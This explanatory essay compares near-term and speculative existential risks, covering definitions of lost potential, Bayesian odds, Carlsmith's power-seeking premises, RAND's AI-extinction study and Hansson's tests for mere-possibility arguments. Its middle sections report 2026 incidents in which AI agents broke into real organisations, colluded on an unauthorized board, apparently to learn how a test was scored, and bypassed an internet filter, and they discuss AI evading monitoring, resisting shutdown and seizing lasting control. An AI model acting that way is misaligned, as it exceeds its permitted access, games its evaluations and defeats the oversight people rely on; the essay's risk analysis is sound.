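# Telling near-term existential risks from speculative long-run ones, and whether an unforeseeable future is evidence of a bad one

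## What counts as an existential risk, and two ways to divide such risks

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future, and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Commonly cited examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. Most disasters, even very large ones, leave survivors who rebuild and take precautions against the next. No one could do that after an existential catastrophe, so people cannot learn to prevent one by trial and error.

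People worried about existential risks before the term existed. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race, and in the early 1980s Carl Sagan and others modelled how soot from burning cities would affect the climate. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, dates the unified study of existential risk from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Earlier writers had mostly asked whether a particular danger could kill everyone or bring down civilisation, whereas Bostrom asked what could keep humanity from fulfilling its potential, with extinction as one of several possibilities.

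### Extinction and lost potential

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter version is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which doesn't mention extinction separately because extinction would also destroy that potential. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) sorts catastrophes by the outcome they would lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

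*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) first considers defining existential catastrophe as human extinction. Humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must be dying out early. The species itself also doesn't matter, since nothing need be lost if our descendants evolved into a different species with the same capacity for thought and feeling. Greaves therefore revises the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", but still finds it too narrow. It omits a war or pandemic after which a small population survives but advanced civilisation never returns. It also omits a permanent world dictatorship, and extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support but doesn't bring extinction any closer.

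"Potential" covers these cases, but the word needs pinning down. Suppose it means the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best possible future is still possible, so on this reading humanity has lost no potential at all, which seems plainly wrong. She concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. In simplified notation, an event C is then an existential catastrophe if

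E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction (Greaves mentions 50% and 90% as reasonable choices). Put the expected value of the future at 100 before the takeover and at 0 after extinction. If life under the dictatorship is worth nothing and an escape would restore everything, the expected value after the takeover is 1. The loss is 99, and the takeover counts as a catastrophe on either choice of α.

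The formula can wrongly count evidence of a catastrophe as a catastrophe. Suppose the dictatorship is in fact permanent, only its inner circle knows this, and one day everybody else finds out. Expected value given the discovery is far lower than before, so the formula counts the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers a version based on what an event would cause. On that version, the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery is only evidence of it. Similarly, a failure to imagine a good future could be a sign of trouble without being a cause of it.

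Defining existential risk by lost potential includes many more long-run worries than defining it by extinction. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists four classes. In human extinction, humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, meaning roughly the most productive and capable technology that is feasible. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and can't be corrected. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity in good order, but later developments permanently ruin its prospects. Someone who proposes an extinction threat has to explain how everyone dies, whereas the other three kinds of catastrophe can unfold over any length of time without anyone dying early.

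The size of the possible future widens the net further. Bostrom argues that, because the future could be astronomically long, inefficiencies that persist add up to enormous losses, whereas a delay of several million years would be "brief". A defect that looks minor in any one century can qualify if it never goes away. And whether something is a defect may be a matter of dispute. Bostrom points out that extinction and stagnation are descriptive categories, while flawed realisation and ruination depend on a judgement about which futures are worth having. He would count an outcome as an existential risk even where the only doubt is whether it would be bad. (Greaves notes that philosophers disagree about extinction too: it is enormously bad if the goodness of the world is the sum of everyone's welfare, and less clearly so on views that look only at effects on particular people.)

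The broader definition is still better, since a permanent world dictatorship should count as an existential risk. But it groups together threats supported by very different evidence, so separating them requires a criterion other than the definition.

### When a threat could strike, and how well anyone knows its steps

Existential risks differ in when they could do irreversible damage and in how well anyone knows the steps by which they would do it. The usual contrast between near-term risks and speculative long-run ones combines these two differences, even though a near-term risk can also be speculative.

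| | Steps largely known | Steps partly known or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Could strike within decades** | Nuclear war | Gradual loss of human influence to AI (perhaps near, steps partly known) |
| **Much further off** | The Sun's eventual heating of the Earth | Drift of human values over many centuries (steps unknown) |

Nuclear war is the standard case of a near threat with known steps. Beard and Torres give the chain as conflict, firestorms, soot in the stratosphere and famine. The further step from famine to no recovery would make nuclear war an existential catastrophe, but it has the least support. In 2002 Bostrom did not claim that an all-out war would kill everyone; he pointed to poorly understood climatic effects and the possible collapse of civilisation. His 2013 paper adds that one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually, so anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent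 needs to explain why they would not.

The expanding Sun is a very long-run threat but not a speculative one. It will overheat the Earth in about a billion years, by Bostrom's figure. Nobody knows whether this will be a catastrophe for anyone. If people or their successors are living well on other planets by then, Greaves would not count the loss of the Earth as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom does not count humanity's end as one if physical limits cause it after humanity has already realised much of its potential.

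People could gradually lose influence to AI by handing over work and decisions until they cannot take them back. This risk may be near-term, although only some of its steps are clear. Bostrom (2013) describes a related risk, in which economic and evolutionary competition among machine intelligences erodes humanity's long-term prospects.

Value drift is the hardest to understand. Bostrom counted the erosion of our core values by evolutionary development among the "whimpers", his term for slow declines of a civilisation that has moved beyond present human limits. He accepted that this might take a long time, but argued that choices made soon may settle whether it happens, because the process could be difficult or impossible to halt once it has begun. If he is right, the last chance to prevent a harm may come long before anyone feels it.

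For that reason, the date that matters is that of the irreversible step, after which recovery is impossible. A pathway is a stated sequence of steps from present conditions to an existential catastrophe, including the irreversible step. A threat is near-term if it could reach its irreversible step within a stated horizon, and long-run if no one expects it to. Thirty years is a convenient but arbitrary horizon. A threat is speculative, whatever its date, if it rests on steps for which there is little or no evidence. Drift of values is in the far row because most people who worry about it imagine centuries of change. If there were a good argument that its irreversible step would come in the next twenty years, it would move up a row but remain just as speculative.

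### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

How well people know the steps also limits what kind of number they can put on a threat. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" when the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar cases is known, by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" when a situation is too close to unique for anyone to form such a group.

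Asteroids come close to risk in Knight's sense. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every half a million years, which makes the chance in any thirty-year period roughly 1 in 17,000. (An impact that killed everyone would probably take a larger and rarer body.) For nuclear war, by contrast, Greaves quotes President Kennedy as putting the chance of all-out war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy had no series of similar crises to count, so his figure was a judgement expressed as a probability.

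Knight saw that people do this all the time, and he held that in a single isolated case it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. It matters when someone can pool many cases, as an insurer does, so that the errors partly cancel. He thought a sensible person would hardly ever treat a decision as completely isolated, except perhaps one that staked a whole fortune or a life. The survival of humanity seems to be an exception of this kind, since there are no other cases to pool it with.

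By "probability", Bostrom means the degree of belief that a reasonable observer would have on the available evidence, so an existential risk need not be a "risk" in Knight's sense. In his example, an empty cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. He even counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk, because some people at the time feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, though physicists now know that it could not have. This is a reasonable way to think about decisions, and it keeps people from dismissing a threat just because nobody can measure its probability. But in 2002 he wrote that nuclear war is an existential risk so long as we cannot be sure that it would not exterminate us. A great many imaginable threats meet that standard, so classifying something as an existential risk gives very little information about how probable it is.

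Some threats involve deeper uncertainty than Knight described. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, notes that textbooks usually treat uncertainty as if only the probabilities were unknown. Under what he calls great uncertainty, people may also not know what their options are, what could result from each, whether the experts are reliable, or how to value the outcomes. His example was nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules. Critics feared self-replicating devices that might replace the human race, though nobody knew whether such devices were feasible or what they would look like. Enthusiasts promised cheap solar energy and cures for major diseases with no better evidence. Hansson observed that each side recognized the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played down the uncertainty in its own.

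The drift of values over centuries is very uncertain in nearly every respect. No one can list the values people might come to hold, or say with confidence which of them would be a loss. Someone could still assign it a probability, but that number would rest on much less evidence than Kennedy's estimate.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Where there are no frequencies to count, people can still ask whether an observation should make them more or less confident, and by how much. Bayes' rule answers this, and it is easiest to use with odds. If one hypothesis is four times as probable as its rival, the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. The rule is

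new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

and the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

Suppose you wonder whether your neighbours are on holiday. You think it four times as likely that they aren't, so the odds of a holiday are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. At nine in the evening, you see that their windows are dark. If they were on holiday, the windows would be dark on 90% of evenings (a timer occasionally switches on a lamp). If they weren't, the windows would still be dark on 30% of evenings, because they go out or go to bed early. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the original odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The dark windows are evidence of a holiday, but your neighbours are still more likely not to be on one.

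An observation can fit a hypothesis perfectly without supporting it, so the 90% alone is not enough to change the odds. Suppose you also notice that there is no car in the drive. They always keep the car in the garage, so the drive would be empty whether or not they had gone away. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay the same.

Repeated observations are not always independent evidence. A dark living room adds little to a dark kitchen, because one evening out leaves both rooms dark. Multiplying by 3 for each room would be right only if, given that the family is at home, a dark kitchen made a dark living room no more likely.

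Two questions remain, and they need different methods. The first is how to tell whether a claim that something could end humanity or ruin its future describes a process that could finish within decades or a general worry about where history may lead. The second is whether some people are right to conclude that the future will probably go badly because no one can describe a good outcome. The answer depends on a likelihood ratio, which compares how often people would fail to describe a good outcome if the future were going to be bad with how often they would fail if it were going to be good.

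## Writing a threat down as a sequence of steps

A pathway to an existential catastrophe has four parts: a present condition that makes the threat possible, a trigger that sets it off, a way for the harm to reach everyone, and a reason no one can recover. Most warnings concentrate on the condition and the trigger. The spread and the failure to recover get less attention, although they distinguish an existential catastrophe from a very large disaster.

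*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) argues that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time. Soil erosion, deforestation and pollution are well-measured harms, but they don't seem to meet these conditions. ÓhÉigeartaigh expects them to make civilisation less resilient but finds a direct link to extinction implausible.

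Once someone has written the steps down, the next job is to ask what supports each of them. There are four possible answers:

- It has happened. An asteroid ten kilometres across struck the Earth 66 million years ago and is the leading explanation for the mass extinction of that time.
- It has a measured precursor, meaning a smaller or weaker event of the same kind. Diseases carried by European colonists killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, which is a precursor of a pandemic that kills nearly everyone.
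- It follows from established theory. No one has watched the Sun overheat the Earth, but the physics of stars leaves little doubt that it will.
- It is assumed. Nothing like it has happened, and no well-supported theory implies it.

A threat has an identifiable pathway when no essential step is merely assumed. A step is essential if the catastrophe could not happen without it.

These grades describe evidence, not probabilities. Large asteroids have hit the Earth, but astronomers have tracked about 95% of near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact of that size in the coming century. A step that is only assumed today may also turn out to be true. Citing a precursor also requires an argument that the larger event is possible. A disease that kills 90% of people is still far from causing extinction, because the last few per cent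 live in remote places, have unusual immunity or isolate themselves.

### Nuclear war and loss of control of AI

The table applies the procedure to nuclear war followed by a collapse of the climate, and to loss of control of advanced AI.

| Part | Nuclear war | Support | Advanced AI | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present condition | Nine countries hold about 12,500 warheads | Exists now | Companies run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) on real computer networks | Exists now |
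| Trigger | Large powers fire much of their arsenals at each other | Precursors: the bombings of 1945, the Cuban Missile Crisis | Agents act without authorisation | Has happened |
| | | | Agents seek power over people on a large scale and resist correction | Assumed, with a disputed theory behind it |
| Spread | Soot blocks sunlight, harvests fail and famine follows across the world | Theory, though scientists dispute the amount of soot | AI systems gain lasting control of what people need in order to live and govern themselves | Assumed |
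| Failure to recover | Survivors never rebuild | Assumed | People can never take control back | Assumed |

Most of the scientific dispute about nuclear war concerns how much soot would form and spread. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, who estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States. In a 2019 study, Reisner and colleagues predicted less soot and milder effects. Even under the worse estimate, about 3 billion people would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats.

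Nuclear war therefore has an identifiable pathway to a global famine but not to an existential catastrophe, because the failure to rebuild is still an assumption. Better climate models alone can't show whether survivors would rebuild.

The most discussed AI pathway begins with people building a system that can plan and reason better than they can. Such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle to its goals, get round it, and then remake the environment with no regard for whether people survive. This pathway has more assumed steps than the nuclear one, and they come earlier in the sequence. Until recently, even unauthorised action by an AI on real systems would have counted as seen only in experiments.

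### What the incidents of 2026 support

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

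At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

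These incidents show that one step of the pathway is no longer speculative. AI agents have acted without authorisation on real systems, and in the Hugging Face attack they did so together and in large numbers.

The incidents give much less support to the later steps. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and had moved to contain them. A week is worryingly long, but far short of lasting control. METR also judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Their means were serious, but that goal is much narrower than seeking power over people in general.

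The incidents are much weaker evidence of an eventual catastrophe than their drama suggests. Early break-ins are likely both in a world where people eventually lose control of AI and in one where companies make embarrassing mistakes, fix them and go on to build safe systems. The likelihood ratio is probably still above 1, because a world in which control is easy would have fewer such incidents. Evidence that AI could hold lasting control would be of another kind, such as agents that kept operating for months after determined efforts to remove them.

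### Could an AI kill everyone if it tried?

The incidents bear on the trigger, while a 2025 study from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, examined the spread of harm. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The researchers then tried to refute this by working out in detail how an AI might kill everyone. They set aside whether an AI would want to, and counted a scenario as successful only if the whole species died.

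They considered three means, one of which was nuclear weapons. Even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed off the dinosaurs.

An engineered pandemic was a plausible threat, but killing everyone with one would be hard. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would therefore also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that the researchers could neither establish that this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

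Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming, even if an AI accelerated it, would leave habitable places near the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. According to The Sociable, the researchers called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of their hypothesis, but said it was unclear what AI would contribute.

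The researchers identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. The last matters because computers depend on power stations and repair crews, so an AI that killed most people early would probably shut itself down before it could finish. The researchers concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult, but Vermeer adds that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone.

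This work is useful because it replaces a vague fear with physical constraints that others can check. But it covers only three of the possible means, and the researchers noted that an attacker might combine several. They also assumed the AI had a motive, so their results don't show how likely such a motive is.

Another objection concerns the order of events. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had taken permanent control would not need to hurry, because it could carry out its plans over any length of time. It could also use some people against others, as many human perpetrators of genocide have done. If so, the irreversible step is the loss of control, perhaps long before anyone dies, and the difficulty of killing everyone quickly matters less. The definition of existential catastrophe supports this, since a permanent loss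 of control would destroy humanity's potential even if everyone were alive. But the argument depends almost entirely on control being permanent, which is the claim with the least evidence.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In April 2021, Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to set out the whole AI pathway step by step. His argument concerned systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans. In this argument, a system is misaligned if it would seek power in ways its designers did not intend.

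Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The short labels below come from Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

| Premise: by 2070 ... | Probability, given the premises above |
|---|---|
| Possibility: it will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
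| Alignment difficulty: aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Power-seeking: some misaligned systems will seek power over people, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment: the problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

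The product is about 5%. Carlsmith said that readers should treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also had a general worry that such detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

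These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The first two premises were forecasts in 2021, but AI companies now build agents and compete to sell them. If you treat both premises as certain and keep Carlsmith's other figures, the product rises to about 10%. The other figures should change too. The incidents of 2026 make it more plausible that companies will deploy systems that misbehave, but they also give people a reason to respond.

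Carlsmith expected such incidents and called them warning shots. He thought they would help, though not necessarily enough. A company might train away the visible behaviour without changing the system's underlying objective, and a more capable system would be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would notice. Fewer incidents could therefore mean that the problem was solved or that it had become harder to see.

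Power-seeking is the premise that depends most on theory. The usual argument for it is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for achieving almost any goal, so agents with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this means agents will seek it. Money would help him get much of what he wants, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and regard that outcome as acceptable. Slight misalignment wouldn't be enough, since a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous.

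Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to express the idea mathematically in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states of the world and assigns a value to each. Shutdown is a single state, but an agent that stays on can reach many. Most ways of shuffling the values among the states therefore favour staying on.

Thorstad replies that counting shuffles reveals little about the values an agent will have. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those numbers are easy to swap on paper, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. He also imagines adding a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. By the same method, most agents would end up counting sheep for ever. Either people therefore have an easy defence against dangerous AI, or counting shuffles doesn't predict behaviour.

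This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as proof that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models understand morality too well to go badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. But a good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a long task. A model could probably explain why it is wrong to break into another company to learn how a test is scored, and still do it. Catastrophic power-seeking is still an assumed step, though unauthorised action in pursuit of smaller goals is not.

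### Errors in multiplying steps

Other readers of Carlsmith's argument objected to the arithmetic. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure "much too low". The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about the method, because splitting any threat into steps and multiplying their probabilities can go wrong in several ways.

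Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war in the next thirty years is 10%, and one in twenty such wars would begin with a failed missile test during a dispute over an island. The probability of that story is only 0.5%, but it can feel more likely than "a nuclear war" because it is easier to picture. A pathway should therefore include only the details that evidence can bear on. Here that means leaving out the island, which adds nothing to the argument, and including the amount of soot, which matters a great deal.

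Splitting a claim too finely causes the opposite mistake. Suppose you think a claim is 50% likely, and someone asks you to divide it into ten steps and estimate the probability of each given those before it. To get back to 50%, your estimates would have to average about 93%. Most people hesitate to give such a high number ten times, especially when each step invites doubt. If you say 85% each time, your estimate for the whole claim falls to 20%, although you have learned nothing new. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tested his own estimate by reducing the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he had become used to his earlier numbers.

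Treating linked steps as independent can distort the answer even more. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI system to evade monitoring, resist shutdown and survive every later attempt to remove it. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the system is far more capable than its overseers, in which case each step is 90% likely, and that otherwise each step is 5% likely. Each step then has an overall probability of 22%, and multiplying the three probabilities together gives about 1%. The correct answer is nearly 15%, because a system that can manage one of these steps can probably manage the others.

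Links between steps can also make a threat less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI agents cause a major disaster, and a 40% chance that the damage would then grow out of control if nobody reacted, for a total of 20%. If governments would respond to the disaster by switching such systems off, the chance of further growth might fall to 10%, and the total to 5%. Carlsmith allows for such links by estimating the probability of each premise given the earlier ones. Thorstad restates the premises as separate claims, which is harmless when he examines them one at a time, but it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities in that form.

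Finally, a single pathway leaves out the other ways in which the same catastrophe could happen. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

so a person who examined each route and dismissed it as unlikely would miss a substantial risk. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this distinction to contrast Carlsmith, whose six conditions must all hold, with Soares, who later argued that any one of several conditions could be enough for a catastrophe.

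The sum works only if the routes are separate. If all ten require an AI that can run without human maintenance, and there is a 3% chance that anyone builds one, the total cannot exceed 3% however many routes there are. RAND's list of four requirements is therefore useful beyond the three cases in the study. If every route to extinction by AI needs all four, thinking of more routes does not raise the risk above the probability that an AI has all of them. Someone who thinks the risk is higher would have to show that some routes don't need all four, as the Existential Risk Observatory tries to do with its point about patience.

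The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He thinks Carlsmith's breakdown of the problem biases people towards low estimates because it asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Lifland would rather ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose reaching that state takes three achievements, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it. The chance of all three is 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of falling short. The chance of catastrophe is lower than 49%, since people may live in danger for a long time without disaster. But the framing still affects which outcome seems to need explaining, so it is worth writing the steps out both ways and looking for the reason if the answers disagree.

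### How much detail a pathway needs

Sceptics often say that AI pathways are too vague to grade. After researchers at Anthropic warned in September 2026 that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) addressed how exactly that would happen. Its answer began with "two broad paths", which a sceptic would call an example of this vagueness.

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks the demand for detail is reasonable. When the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they made claims about which materials could undergo fission, how a runaway reaction would produce an explosion, how Germany's trade policy was relevant, and what American institutions should do. But Nielsen, who is himself worried about AI, gives three reasons why it is hard to make a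 similar case about a superhuman system. Any route to catastrophe that people can now describe in detail didn't take superhuman intelligence to find. Any sufficiently strong argument would probably lead people to prevent the catastrophe. And most people who could work out a detailed route are wisely reluctant to develop or publish it.

The point about superhuman intelligence is the strongest. If a system could find methods that no human has thought of, people couldn't describe them in advance, but they also couldn't describe them if no such methods existed. A missing description is therefore probable either way, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. So sceptics can't treat vagueness as proof that there is no danger, but vagueness isn't evidence of danger either. The same argument could be used to excuse vagueness in a warning about hostile aliens.

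The other two reasons explain less. A strong argument may well stop a catastrophe, but it can still describe what would happen if nobody acted, as Szilard and Einstein did. Researchers are sensible to hesitate before publishing a description that could help someone cause harm, but they can still study the threat carefully in general terms. The RAND researchers described which kinds of attack fall short and what an attacker would need, and a reader can check much of their reasoning.

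A pathway can also specify what a system would achieve without specifying how. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't name the moves that will beat him, but he can be confident that he will lose, because grandmasters have a long record of beating beginners. AI systems have no such record of taking lasting control of anything important. Researchers could still test parts of the claim in controlled settings, without writing down a plan for killing people, by checking whether agents can hide from monitoring, copy themselves, acquire money and computing power, or continue after people try to stop them.

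Evidence of this kind can arrive quickly. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American military adviser who knew explosives well, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Without modern physics, it would seem impossible that two inert pieces of metal, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city when brought together. A few decades earlier, anyone who wrote down a pathway to nuclear war would have had to mark the explosion as assumed. Given the evidence they had, that would have been the right grade until physicists measured fission.

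## Testing a threat that is known only to be possible

An assumed step can turn out to be true, as one did with the atomic bomb. But nobody can take every threat with an assumed step seriously, because people can invent an unlimited number of them. Almost any action, for example, could conceivably start a quarrel that ends in a war. Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for reasoning that draws a conclusion about what to do from only the fact that something could happen.

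Some of these arguments can settle a decision. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously put the pistol down. In a contrasting case, someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, because they might prove toxic after years of use. This warning is much weaker, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

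### Hansson's two tests

A warning based on a mere possibility has this form:

1. Doing A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore, people should not do A.

Hansson gives two ways to defeat it. The test of alternative effects is a search for an opposite result of the same action, which would add these lines:

4. Doing A can also lead to B′, which is no less plausible than B.
5. Bringing about B′ is at least as urgent as avoiding B.
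6. Therefore, people should do A.

The test of alternative causes is a search for an equally bad result of not acting. It adds different lines to the original argument:

4. If people don't do A, B′ is no less plausible than B would be if they did.
5. Avoiding B′ is at least as urgent as avoiding B.
6. Therefore, people should do A.

Here B′ can be the same harm as B, in which case the fifth line is unnecessary.

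Hansson admits in a note that the final line is often too strong. If B′ and B are equally urgent, the counterargument only cancels the original one, and people still need some other reason to do A.

Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020) traces the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism to a 1998 article based on falsified data, and notes that later studies found no difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Science can't prove that the vaccine will never contribute to autism in anyone. But it is just as possible that the vaccine protects against autism, or that strawberry ice cream causes it. These possibilities cancel the warning, but they don't give anyone a reason to vaccinate a child. That reason is the danger of measles, which can even lead to a fatal brain disease.

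The pistol warning passes both tests. Nothing the visitor could gain by pulling the trigger would be worth his life, and he won't shoot himself if he puts the gun down. Everyone also knows how a loaded pistol kills, so the only doubt is whether this one is loaded.

The same tests apply to hopes. Enthusiasts argued for nanotechnology by saying it might provide a cheap way to take the salt out of seawater. Hansson replies that biotechnology might do so instead, and nobody knows which is more likely. Without at least an outline of how the technology would work, the hope supports research in general but not nanotechnology in particular.

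B′ is "no less plausible" than B if it is at least as plausible, or if nobody can tell which is more plausible. Hansson words it this way so that people can't use a bare possibility to offset real evidence. If trials showed that the drug-carrying devices were toxic, it wouldn't be enough to reply that they might cure something. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls such symmetry arguments "weak and preliminary", because more detailed considerations will make them obsolete. That seems right, but the arguments still help show who needs to supply the details.

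### A procedure in five steps

In 2011 Hansson made the two tests the third of five steps. The first step is to look for possibilities that point in different directions, because people otherwise tend to consider only those that somebody has already raised or that favour their own side. This danger is greatest when one side of a dispute has more money or passion than the other.

The second step is scientific evaluation, which can make a vague possibility more specific or refute it. In 1969 there was a scare about polywater, a supposed form of water that would convert all of Earth's natural water into more of itself and destroy all life. Its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and scientists soon showed that it didn't exist. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared that its collisions would destroy the Earth and sued to stop it. A major reason for dismissing this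 fear was that particles from space with as much energy or more hit the planet all the time.

The fourth step, after the two tests, is to judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. A possibility is more serious if it is novel, if its effects are unlimited in space or time, and if it interferes with a complex system. Experience is a poor guide to something novel, and an unlimited harm leaves no unaffected place from which to recover. But these criteria can't separate real dangers from imaginary ones. Polywater would have met all three, which is a good reason to do the science first.

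The last step is hypothetical retrospection. You imagine looking back on a decision from each of the futures that might follow it, and ask whether you could defend it given what you knew at the time. For example, you might choose between having an apple and tossing a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If you toss the coin and lose, you may be disappointed, but you can still defend your choice. The aim is to find a course of action that is acceptable from each of these futures.

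### Could advanced AI cause extinction?

Suppose the only argument against building advanced AI is that it could kill everyone. It could also save everyone, perhaps by helping scientists stop an engineered pandemic. If neither possibility has any support, nobody can say which is more plausible, and preventing extinction is as urgent as not causing it. The argument therefore fails the test of alternative effects.

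People who worry about AI usually give an argument for their warning. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, reviews the argument that advanced systems would seek power. The later steps of that argument are still assumptions, but the incidents of 2026 support an early one. An unsupported hope that AI will save humanity can't cancel out a warning backed by an argument and some evidence.

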